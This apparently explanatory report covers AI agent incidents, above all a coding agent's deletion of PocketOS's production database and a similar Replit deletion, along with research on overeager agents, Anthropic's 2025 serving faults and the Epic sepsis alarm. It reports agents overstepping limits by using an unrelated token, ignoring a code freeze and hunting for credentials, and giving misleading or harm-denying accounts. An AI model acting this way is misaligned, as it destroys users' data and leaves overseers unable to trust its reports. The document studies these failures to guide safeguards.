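Security specialists do not regard prompt injection as solved. In June 2026 Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, called it an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). The next month, four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) traces all four attacks to one shared flaw. Microsoft's *CVE 2026 42824* describes a later Copilot flaw in almost the same way as EchoLeak, as an injection that let an unauthorised attacker obtain information over a network. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw when it published the record.

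Few prompt injection attacks have caused known harm, which is the best argument against alarm. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that OWASP still put prompt injection at the top of its 2026 list of risks for language model applications. Criminals may still find stolen passwords and ordinary fraud easier. Some attacks may also go unnoticed, since a victim of an attack like EchoLeak would see nothing unusual. The small number of incidents is therefore some reassurance about the past, but a poor guide to what will happen once agents have more data and authority.

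Gruss, whose company sells protection against such attacks, told Goldman in 2025 that every Fortune 500 company he knew was "terrified of getting agents to production". If he described the fear accurately, it did not hold companies back for long. McKinsey's survey found that many large companies were scaling agents by mid-2026.

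## A coding agent that deleted a live database: PocketOS in April 2026

On Friday 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Unlike EchoLeak, which needed an attacker to write an email, the deletion involved no attacker. PocketOS got its data back two days later.

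### From a staging task to a deleted volume

The founder of PocketOS, Jer Crane, posted his account on X the next day under the title *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of a service where engineers test changes before customers get them. It ran into a credential mismatch, a problem with login details. Instead of stopping to ask, it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a virtual disk that PocketOS rented from the hosting company Railway.

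To do this, the agent needed an access token, a string of characters that works like a password for software. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for the company's services, but it also allowed deleting volumes. With a single command to Railway's API, the agent deleted the volume that held the production database and its backups. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

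Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes. He restored the newest backup he could find, which was three months old. On Saturday morning customers came to collect their cars, and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

Sources give different dates for the deletion. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, calls Sunday 26 April the day after the incident, which would put it on Saturday 25 April. But Crane wrote that Saturday that it had happened on Friday afternoon, and the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page also gives Friday's date, 24 April.

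### Where the founder and Railway disagree

Railway gave its version a few days later in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post by its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab. The two accounts match on the command and the token but differ on the backups.

Crane wrote that Railway stored backups in the same volume as the data, so one command destroyed both. Abdelwahab wrote that the command made the backups look unavailable in Railway's customer dashboard, and that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site. Crane was right about what a customer could see and use, and the *Backups* page of Railway's documentation warns, "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." But he did not know about the copies at the other site.

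The accounts also differ on how much data was lost, mainly because they were written at different times. Crane first posted that three months of bookings were gone, and Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, reported the loss as permanent. After the recovery, Abdelwahab wrote that the customer had all its data back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the restoration as "apparently in full", while PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026) mentions only "a more recent backup". These accounts do not give the age of the recovered copy, so the last few bookings before the deletion may be missing. Still, the main harm was a weekend of disruption. The OECD's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, lists "significant data loss" and is out of date.

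Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both told the press that the recovery took 30 minutes from when the two men got in touch. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that it took two days. Most of that time was probably spent getting the request to someone who could act on it.

Other customers can't count on the same help. Railway support told a customer in a thread on the company's forum, *Recover deleted rows from SQLite on Railway Volume*, that Railway does "not offer data recovery for user-initiated actions".

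Crane complained that every Railway token had full power over everything. According to Abdelwahab, customers could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, such as staging. Crane's token had the broadest access, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's steps for creating a token made this the easiest choice. But those limits don't restrict which actions a token allows, so a token meant for changing web addresses in production could probably still have deleted the production volume.

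### The agent's "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane treats this as an admission "on the record". PC Gamer concluded that the AI knew it was breaking its guidelines and went ahead anyway.

The agent's reply does not establish why it deleted the volume. A language model asked to explain a disaster writes a plausible answer from the text it was given, which here included the rules, the command and a question from an upset customer. The explanation may be correct, since the command is consistent with a wrong guess about staging. But a log of the agent's actions would be better evidence, because it would show whether the agent looked up the volume before deleting it.

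*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 96 reported incidents on isolated computers and used ordinary code to check whether an agent had done damage. Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm in 136 sessions, and in 77 of them its final message omitted or denied the harm. If agents so often misreport what they did, that is a further reason to doubt their explanations of why they did it.

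### Four causes, and what could have caught them

| Cause | Test that could have found it | Control that could have prevented or limited the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent guessed | Give it vague tasks on a duplicate system and check what it changes | Approval before destructive commands |
| The token covered the whole account | Search engineers' computers for tokens and try what each one allows | A narrower token, stored where the agent cannot read it |
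| The API deleted at once | Delete a trial volume through the API and try to undo it | A delay before permanent deletion |
| The backups went with the volume | Delete a trial volume and try to restore it | A copy under a separate account |

Anthropic had already seen agents search for authentication tokens before the PocketOS incident. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes the company's Opus 4.6 report on "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens in internal pilot usage". Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published a month before the incident, describes an agent that searched configuration files for other tokens after a login error. Anthropic warned in the Opus 4.6 system card that its automated audit was "guaranteed to miss some very rare failures". Its internal pilot did find this one, but that did not protect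 a customer that kept a powerful token within the agent's reach.

Two groups of researchers have since tested how readily agents overstep. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 69 kinds of maintenance task, each worded 32 ways. Some wordings named the exact item to delete, and others used phrases like "the old one". In 56% to 68% of the runs where an agent acted, it changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary. Hints that a mistake would affect a shared or live system barely made the agents more cautious. Ji and colleagues attribute the PocketOS deletion partly to instructions that did not limit the agent to staging. That explanation seems weak, because by Crane's account nobody had asked the agent to delete anything.

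*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how often agents overstep when given harmless requests. It used 500 of them, such as tidying a folder that also held the only backup of some production passwords. The results depended heavily on the product around the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in a product that asks before continuing, and in as many as 27.7% in products that do not. Claude Code never overstepped when the request spelled out what it was allowed to touch, but it did so in 17.1% of the same scenarios without that passage. Real users rarely write such a list, so a company that includes one in its own tests will underestimate how often the agent oversteps.

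Crane says Cursor's instructions and his own project's written rules both told the agent not to do this sort of thing. Wang and colleagues found that repeating a rule helps little. In the rebuilt incidents that models most often got wrong, harm still occurred in 67% to 80% of sessions after the researchers restated the rule in the user's message. A note that named the danger and its consequence, such as "the tests drop the production database", worked better, though someone has to know about the danger to write it. With such a note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions.

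Requiring approval is safer than relying on a written rule, but Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone does not prove that users are careless. As an alternative, Anthropic built an automatic check that blocks risky commands. It let through about nine of 52 real overeager actions (17%) and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary ones. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that most plans would use this check by default. The check is a clear improvement for people who had turned off approvals, but Anthropic advises against using it to replace careful human review of important systems.

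The token broke the principle of least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the access a task needs. The furniture retailer's chat assistant, for example, should have a token that can do nothing except refund up to £50 on an existing order, so that a wrong guess costs at most £50. Least privilege takes work because someone has to list what each task needs and update the list when the task changes. A penetration test that included engineers' computers would probably have found Crane's token, since intruders routinely look for stored passwords.

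Railway's dashboard protected customers against mistakes by giving them 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but its API deleted volumes immediately. Abdelwahab explains that automated scripts had always relied on the API to carry out commands without further confirmation. This made sense when engineers wrote and checked every script in advance, but an agent writes its commands as it goes, and they may run before anyone reads them.

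The backups were the simplest thing to test. If PocketOS had created a spare volume, backed it up, deleted it and tried to restore it, Crane would have learned within an hour that his backups were not enough. Red-teaming Claude would have revealed nothing about the backups, the API or the token.

### Who was responsible

Railway's API executed a valid command sent with a valid token. Many people therefore thought it didn't matter that an agent had sent it. A careless employee, a badly written script or a thief with Crane's laptop could have deleted the same volume. According to Computing, many users on X blamed PocketOS. In a forum thread started by sungkhum, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one Railway customer thought others would be fine if they didn't leave a production key "in a random file". Companies also lost databases before they had agents. GitLab deleted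 a production database in 2017, and Ji and colleagues modelled some of their tasks on that incident.

Crane accepts part of this, writing that "our mistake was having a production key on our computer," according to PC Gamer. But he compares Cursor and Railway to a carmaker whose airbags do not exist. Cursor advertised guardrails that could stop destructive commands, and Railway was encouraging customers to connect agents to its service.

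The counterargument is that agents look for workarounds in ways people rarely do. A script written to change web addresses would never have deleted a volume, however powerful its token. An employee could have, but most employees with a login problem would ask a colleague before trying a password from an unrelated file. Abdelwahab adds that agents work faster than people, often fail to distinguish production from staging, and tend to carry on after a mistake where a person would ask for help. Railway has an interest in blaming the agent, but Anthropic's records of its own agents support much of this argument.

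Anyone with the token could have done the damage, but the agent made it much more likely. A forgotten token is fairly safe while nobody goes looking for it. Once agents search through files to finish their tasks, a company has to assume they will find and use any credentials there.

PocketOS was responsible for the exposed token, and Cursor for a guardrail that did not work. Most of the responsibility for the size of the loss lies with Railway, because it could protect every customer with one change to its API. A better model would have been a less reliable fix than that change, and Crane stressed that he was already using the best one on sale. When Wang and colleagues tested five models on rebuilt incidents, differences between models explained only 2% of the variation in how often harm occurred, while differences between incidents explained 75%.

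### What Railway changed

Railway's *Changelog #0288* announced that volumes deleted through the API would now stay recoverable for 48 hours, as they do when deleted through the dashboard. Abdelwahab writes that the company also delayed the deletion of backups and would make each token's level of access clearer. He recommends that agents use a newer connection, where the user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may reach. Its tokens expire quickly and are never stored in a file. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project, so he goes too far when he claims that it cannot "go rogue" because the connection offers only a fixed set of tools.

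Making an action reversible is often better than asking for approval, because it does not interrupt anyone and still works when the person in charge was not paying attention. But somebody has to notice the mistake in time. Crane noticed within minutes, while a company that deletes an archive it rarely opens might not notice for months.

The 48-hour delay also covers only some deletions. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a Railway customer who had erased tables inside a database asked for the same recovery as PocketOS. The reply was that these were "two very different scenarios", because PocketOS's agent had deleted the volume itself. An agent with a database password can therefore still destroy data without touching the volume. Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone, so they need approval or a strict limit.

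### The Replit deletion of July 2025

A similar accident had happened nine months earlier. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change anything, and repeatedly told the agent not to act without permission. The agent deleted the production database anyway. *SNARE* (2026) gives the loss as 1,206 records about executives and more than 1,196 about companies.

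Replit's agent could reach production data from its development environment, so it did not have to search for a token. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) identifies the same weakness in both cases, poor separation between permission to develop and permission to change production. It also notes that the Replit agent reportedly gave misleading information about whether the data could be restored, so investigators have to rely on logs and backups instead. The PocketOS agent's confession sounded more honest, but investigators should check it against logs and backups too.

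Wang and colleagues rebuilt the Replit incident with a set of software tests that used the live database. Running these tests, a normal step after fixing a bug, erased the records. Current models erased them this way in about half of the sessions. In a control version, where the tests used a temporary database, all 15 sessions left the records intact. The shared database is therefore enough to cause such a loss, even if the agent never decides to delete anything. Two commercial products, Codex and Claude Code, each asked for permission in all three of their sessions, but six sessions are too few to show that they always would.

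### How often agents cause such damage

Nobody knows how often coding agents destroy data. Fortune (2026) notes that AI developers have no obligation to report such incidents, so researchers depend on press reports, company statements and victims who choose to speak. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the evidence on prevalence as sparse, but argues that this does not make protecting an exposed production system less urgent. The test results of Ji, Qu and their colleagues cannot be used to estimate the rate, because the researchers designed the tasks to tempt agents into mistakes.

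Wang and colleagues found 63 incidents first reported in 2025 that met their criteria, and 136 in the first ten months of 2026, a rise from about five a month to about fourteen. Most of the increase came from incidents without an attacker, which rose from 13 to 77, while those with an attacker rose from 50 to 59. Companies were using many more agents in 2026, and journalists were paying more attention, so the increase does not show that a typical agent has become more dangerous.

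Many of the 199 incidents were demonstrations by researchers or tests by AI companies. Among the 72 that harmed real users or organisations, the most common harm was data loss, with 32 cases. Only ten of the 72 involved an attacker, and two of those were prompt injections. A company that tests its agents only against attackers will therefore miss most of the ways agents have caused harm.

Newer models have made similar mistakes. In July 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") (Antipov, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production database for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. In September, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described a Claude Code agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds and then apologised.

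## Faults in the software that serves a model: Claude's quality problems in 2025

A fault that makes a model's answers slightly worse is harder to notice than the loss of a database, which Crane discovered within minutes. In August and early September 2025, some users of Claude received poor answers, and Anthropic needed weeks to find out why. The causes were in the serving infrastructure, the hardware and software that run a model and deliver its answers, and the model itself had not changed.

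### Between a trained model and its user

A trained model is a very large set of numbers. When a customer asks the furniture retailer's assistant about a refund, a router sends the request to one of many servers. The server processes it in a batch with other people's requests, and its chips use the model's numbers to calculate a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A sampling program picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

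Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. It sells access directly and through two cloud services, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Each kind of chip needs its own adjustments, and Anthropic aims for the same answer quality on all of them.

Engineers also choose how precisely the chips store numbers. A 16-bit format needs half the memory of a 32-bit one but rounds numbers more coarsely. In the 16-bit format that Anthropic uses for word probabilities, 0.4010 and 0.4005 both become about 0.4004. Such rounding rarely matters unless two parts of the program round differently.

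The sampling program also has settings. Temperature controls how random the choice of word is, and at zero the program should always choose the most probable word. Top-p sampling keeps just enough of the most probable words for their probabilities to reach a threshold, typically 99% or 99.9%, and discards the rest.

A mistake at any of these steps can spoil the answers of a model that passed every test before release.

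### Three overlapping faults

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes what went wrong.

| Fault | Began | Known reach | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | 4 to 18 September, depending on the platform |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Some requests to Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 28 August for the Opus models, 2 September for Sonnet 4 |
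| The most probable word disappeared | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

The first fault sent some ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 that could read up to a million tokens at once. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent many more requests there, and the share of misrouted requests peaked two days later. About 30% of people using Claude Code had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. On Bedrock, the share never exceeded 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%.

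The router was also "sticky", meaning it tended to send a user's later messages to the same server as the first, so a few people had long runs of bad answers while their colleagues had none. Anthropic corrected the routing rules and began releasing the fix on 4 September. FAUN.dev's *Anthropic unveils three infrastructure bugs behind Claude's performance issues* dates the last step of the release, on Bedrock, to 18 September, a day after Anthropic's status-page notice, *Model output quality* (2025), marked the incident as resolved.

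The second fault came from a wrong setting on the TPU servers. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to words that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai greeting, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Willison quotes an early notice in which Anthropic blamed an upgrade of its serving software for 56.5 hours of poor answers from Opus 4.1. Those hours match the dates of this fault. Anthropic undid the upgrade for Opus 4.1 on 28 August, but Sonnet 4 kept producing corrupted text for another five days.

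Returning to an older model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, would not have fixed any of these faults, because the same servers would have run the older model.

### How the most probable word disappeared

The third fault goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable word at temperature zero. The model calculated probabilities in 16 bits, but the compiler, the program that turns engineers' code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits for speed. Two steps could therefore have different values for the same word's probability. In a simplified example, one step finds that the highest probability is 0.4010 and sets that as the cut-off. The next step rounds the same word's probability to 0.4004, so the word falls below the cut-off and is dropped.

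Anthropic added a workaround. In August 2025 its engineers rewrote the sampling code to remove the disagreement and took out the workaround, which they thought was no longer necessary. The workaround had also been hiding a second fault. To save time, the software found the most probable words with an approximate method. This method was supposed to make mistakes only among very unlikely words, but for some models and batch sizes it returned completely wrong results.

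Suppose the retailer's assistant has written "Your refund will arrive within five" and four words could come next. With a top-p threshold of 99.9%, all four remain candidates.

| Next word | Normal probability | Probability if "days" disappears |
|---|---|---|
| days | 80% | 0% |
| working | 15% | 75% |
| weeks | 4% | 20% |
| minutes | 1% | 5% |

The right-hand column divides each remaining probability by their total, 20%. The assistant now writes "working" three times out of four, probably continues with "days", and nobody notices a problem. But the chance that it promises the customer five weeks has risen from 4% to 20%.

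The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Results depended on which operations ran before or after the faulty step, and even on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic undid the change for Haiku 3.5 first, then for Opus 3 after users reported similar problems. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but undid the change there as a precaution. It also switched to an exact method of finding the most probable words, which turned out to slow the model much less than it once had.

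### Why it took weeks to find

Computers report some faults automatically. In June 2026, about 10% of requests to several Claude models failed with an error. According to Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026), the company announced an investigation six minutes after the problem began and fixed it in about two hours. During the quality problems of August 2025, by contrast, every server returned an answer and no alarm went off.

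Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell these reports from the usual complaints. It opened an investigation in late August. By then several faults were causing different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports contradicted each other. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the day of the load-balancing change, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the two because the change looked routine.

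Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks before each change to its infrastructure, and released the change to a small group first. These checks missed the loss of quality, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Anthropic also concluded that it had relied too much on "noisy evaluations", tests whose scores vary by chance.

Random variation in test scores can hide a fault that misroutes a small share of requests. Anthropic did not publish how much worse the misrouted answers were, so as a rough illustration, suppose that a model answers 80% of benchmark questions correctly on the right servers and 50% on the wrong ones. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the average score falls by 0.24 percentage points. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves the score by more than a percentage point. Engineers would need over 400,000 questions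 in each run to detect the drop reliably. The test would miss the fault entirely if they ran it on a correctly configured server instead of through the live router.

### Privacy and diagnosis

Anthropic's privacy rules made the faults harder to find. The rules limit when engineers may look at conversations, especially those that users have not reported, so the engineers could not simply read a few hundred recent chats to find what had gone wrong.

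These limits protect people who share unpublished code, medical questions and company secrets with Claude, and who never agreed to let an engineer read them because a server was misconfigured. Wider access would also increase the risk of leaks. But the delay hurt the same people, and a programmer who had spent August correcting Claude's mistakes might gladly have shown an engineer the conversation.

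Engineers can avoid much of this conflict when the fault is in the serving software. A broken server gives bad answers to anybody's questions, including ones the engineers write. Software can also check for warning signs without showing the text to a person. For example, Anthropic now tests for unexpected characters before deployment.

Users can also choose to share a bad conversation. Anthropic depended on such reports in 2025, but they are a skewed sample because people notice Thai words in an English answer far more easily than a plausible wrong date. Invented test questions are a poor substitute for real conversations when the harm depends on what users say, as it did in the mental health crises among ChatGPT users. A company that reads no conversations may never learn of such harm. But in August 2025, better tests would probably have helped Anthropic more than weaker privacy rules.

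### Later failures at Anthropic and elsewhere

Similar faults soon appeared at OpenAI. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes a week-long investigation into complaints about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The team found no single large cause. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so OpenAI stopped using it. A bug in word selection had made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The team missed at least one fault. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, an account by the outside developer johnzfitch, traces a problem to a security feature that OpenAI had released on 1 October, a month before Tibo's report. The developer reported the problem in January 2026, along with a way to reproduce it.

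In 2026, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI's GLM-5 models produced garbled and repetitive answers. *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"* reports that engineers could reproduce these answers only by simulating heavy traffic. Under that load, a server could reuse a piece of memory before an earlier request had finished with it. A test on a lightly loaded server would have missed this fault, no matter how many questions the test contained.

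*EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 90 such silent errors from vLLM and SGLang, two free programs that many organisations use to serve models. Of the 70 that developers had closed, about 19% came from numerical precision alone. The rest were mistakes in the serving software, in its version of the model or in the code for the chips. One bug, which developers spent months looking for in the wrong places, lowered the score of Google's Gemma 3 on a common benchmark by nearly 30% and made it price a $29 food order at $100.

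Anthropic's next quality problem had different causes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traces a new wave of complaints to three changes in its products:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, because long waits made the program look frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it released a change meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned after an hour away. A bug deleted it again at every later turn, so Claude forgot why it had done things. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
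- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep text between actions to 25 words or fewer. In a later, broader set of tests, one evaluation showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

The serving layer that had failed in 2025 worked properly this time, but the problems were discovered in much the same way. Each change affected different users at different times, the company's tests missed the damage, and users noticed first. The second bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and an unrelated display change hid it in most of the sessions where staff might have seen it.

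Anthropic wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. This is hard to reconcile with the first change, since the company's own tests had shown that less reasoning made Claude slightly less capable. The company did notify users inside the program and let them reverse the change, but most kept the default. Fortune (2026) reported that some customers had cancelled their subscriptions and felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints.

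OpenAI gave much less detail about a similar episode in May 2026. Editor J's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* reports that the head of Codex announced his team had fixed two issues that could explain about 48 hours of poor performance. OpenAI did not publish the causes, so outsiders cannot tell whether they were old.

### Testing the live service

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised to run quality tests continuously on its production systems. Such tests pass through the same router and servers as customers' requests, so they can catch faults that appear only there. They work best when engineers compare parts of the service instead of averaging over all of it. In the earlier calculation, the wrong servers scored 50% and the right ones 80%. Fifty questions to each group would probably reveal that difference, while an average over the whole service would need more than 400,000.

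OpenAI made this kind of comparison by testing each type of hardware separately. For models with public weights, which many companies host, the comparison has to cover the hosts as well. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, found that wrong sampling settings caused a significant share of the odd benchmark scores that users reported early on. It later found subtler but widespread differences between its own service and others running the same model. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a free set of tests that checks the sampling settings first, then looks for particular faults. One test checks picture reading and takes five minutes. Another uses long mathematics problems to expose memory faults that don't show up in short answers. The full set takes about 15 hours on two large servers, which is too long to repeat after every small change.

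After a comparison reveals a difference, engineers still have to find its source. Gu and colleagues built a system that runs the same prompt through the suspect software and a slower, trusted version, then looks for the first step where the calculations differ by more than rounding would explain. It identified the faulty component on the first try in 80% of their test cases.

Zhipu found a warning signal that it could monitor in every live answer. To save time, its servers guess several words ahead, and the model accepts or rejects the guesses. The model accepted unusually few guesses when the text was garbled and unusually many when it was repetitive. The servers now stop an answer when the acceptance rate is abnormal, so nobody has to read the conversation to catch the fault.

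User reports help most when engineers can connect each one to a particular server and software version. OpenAI rebuilt the feedback command in Codex to do this and was soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. In the forum thread *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, someone replied asking users to repeat the problem in a new chat and send in its session number. Such reports are more useful than complaints that the model "feels" worse, but they require unpaid customers to do some of the testing.

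Both companies also decided to have more of their staff use the same version as customers. This takes little effort and would have exposed some of the problems of April 2026, when employees often had a different version. Anthropic promised to roll out changes more gradually when they might reduce Claude's abilities, and to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model.

Customers can do some monitoring themselves. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 connections to models from ten providers every hour for more than four months. It requested a single word each time, compared the probabilities with earlier ones, and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 were in models with public weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. The method is cheap enough for the furniture retailer to use, provided its supplier reveals the probabilities. It doesn't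 show whether a change made the answers worse, so after an alert the retailer would have to rerun its own 1,000 graded chats.

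## A sepsis alarm in new hospitals: drift and monitoring after release

A customer can detect that a supplier has changed a model by tracking the model's word probabilities. But an unchanged model can also become less accurate because its input now describes different people. This happened in US hospitals with the Epic Sepsis Model, an alarm for sepsis, a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. One in three patients who die in US hospitals has sepsis, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often cannot tell at first whether a patient has sepsis.

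Epic Systems released the alarm in 2018. In 2021, 56% of US hospitals and health systems used Epic's records software. The alarm is a statistical formula, much simpler than a language model. Every 15 minutes it calculates a score from 0 to 100 from a patient's record, and staff get an alert if the score reaches a threshold. Epic developed it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation. Hundreds of hospitals were using it before outsiders had tested it properly.

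### The test at Michigan

External validation means testing a model on patients from outside the data its developer used. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports such a test at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The study included 27,697 patients, who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, or 7%.

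The Michigan team's main measure was the AUC, or "area under the curve". This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. The AUC differs from the share of correct answers. A program that never raised an alarm would have been correct for about 93% of these stays, with an AUC of 0.5.

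The AUC covers every possible threshold, but a hospital has to choose one. The results below are for alerts at a score of 6 or higher.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The alarm missed 67% of the sepsis cases, although it went off in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the patients who triggered it had sepsis, so staff had to examine about eight to find one case. The practical benefit was smaller still, because doctors had already given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the alarm flagged. About one in 38 stays with an alert therefore involved a patient with sepsis whom doctors had not treated in time.

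### Why Epic's figure was higher

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, blamed the tool's lower-than-claimed accuracy on two of Epic's choices. Epic had counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, but billing practices differ between hospitals and departments. It had also dated the start of sepsis to when a doctor acted, for example by ordering antibiotics, so the alarm learned partly to predict what doctors had already noticed. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and left out scores that came after a doctor had stepped in.

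The two AUCs differ partly because they measure different things, so the gap between them does not show how much accuracy the model lost by moving to Michigan. Singh did not accuse Epic of making calculation errors.

Later research gives better evidence that the model's performance depends on the hospital. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, pooled three studies of the original model and got an AUC of 0.65. One of those studies covered more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals, where the AUC was between 0.54 and 0.72, below the bottom of Epic's range. Hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses most need a good alarm, but the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the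 model did worse there.

### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees instead of using one weighted formula, and Epic trained it on a clinical definition of sepsis called Sepsis-3. Hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' data.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the updated model at four health systems, all of which had retrained it. Across 227,091 encounters, its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. The old version, running silently on the same patients, had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84. The updated model did better at every site.

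Comparing the AUC of 0.63 in 2021 with 0.92 in 2026 would exaggerate the improvement, because the newer study included people who visited an emergency department and went home. Many of them were plainly not developing sepsis, and such easy cases raise the AUC. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a retrained copy of the new version on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area hospital group. The AUC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department.

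Dutta and colleagues also found that the AUC depended on the definition of sepsis. For the same scores and patients, it was 0.94 with a definition based on Medicare's quality rules, 0.89 with Sepsis-3 and 0.85 with the CDC's definition. A hospital comparing its own result with a published one first has to check that both use the same definition.

False alarms remain common. Wong, Currey and colleagues set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases they counted. Between 13% and 26% of the patients who triggered an alert had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version. Catching 60% of cases required a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so Michigan would have caught fewer cases with Emory's setting.

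Staff see a stream of alerts rather than one result per patient, so an alarm can be less useful than its AUC suggests. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version, without retraining it, on 31,951 stays at Tufts Medicine, also near Boston. The model had an AUC of 0.86 when judged once per stay, with about six false alerts for every true one. When each prediction was judged by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

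Hospitals often mute an alarm for some hours after it goes off. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC fell to 0.53, hardly better than chance. They think early false alarms silenced later alerts for patients who were about to develop sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend muting to reduce alerts. A hospital that follows this advice should test the alarm with muting on, not just the score.

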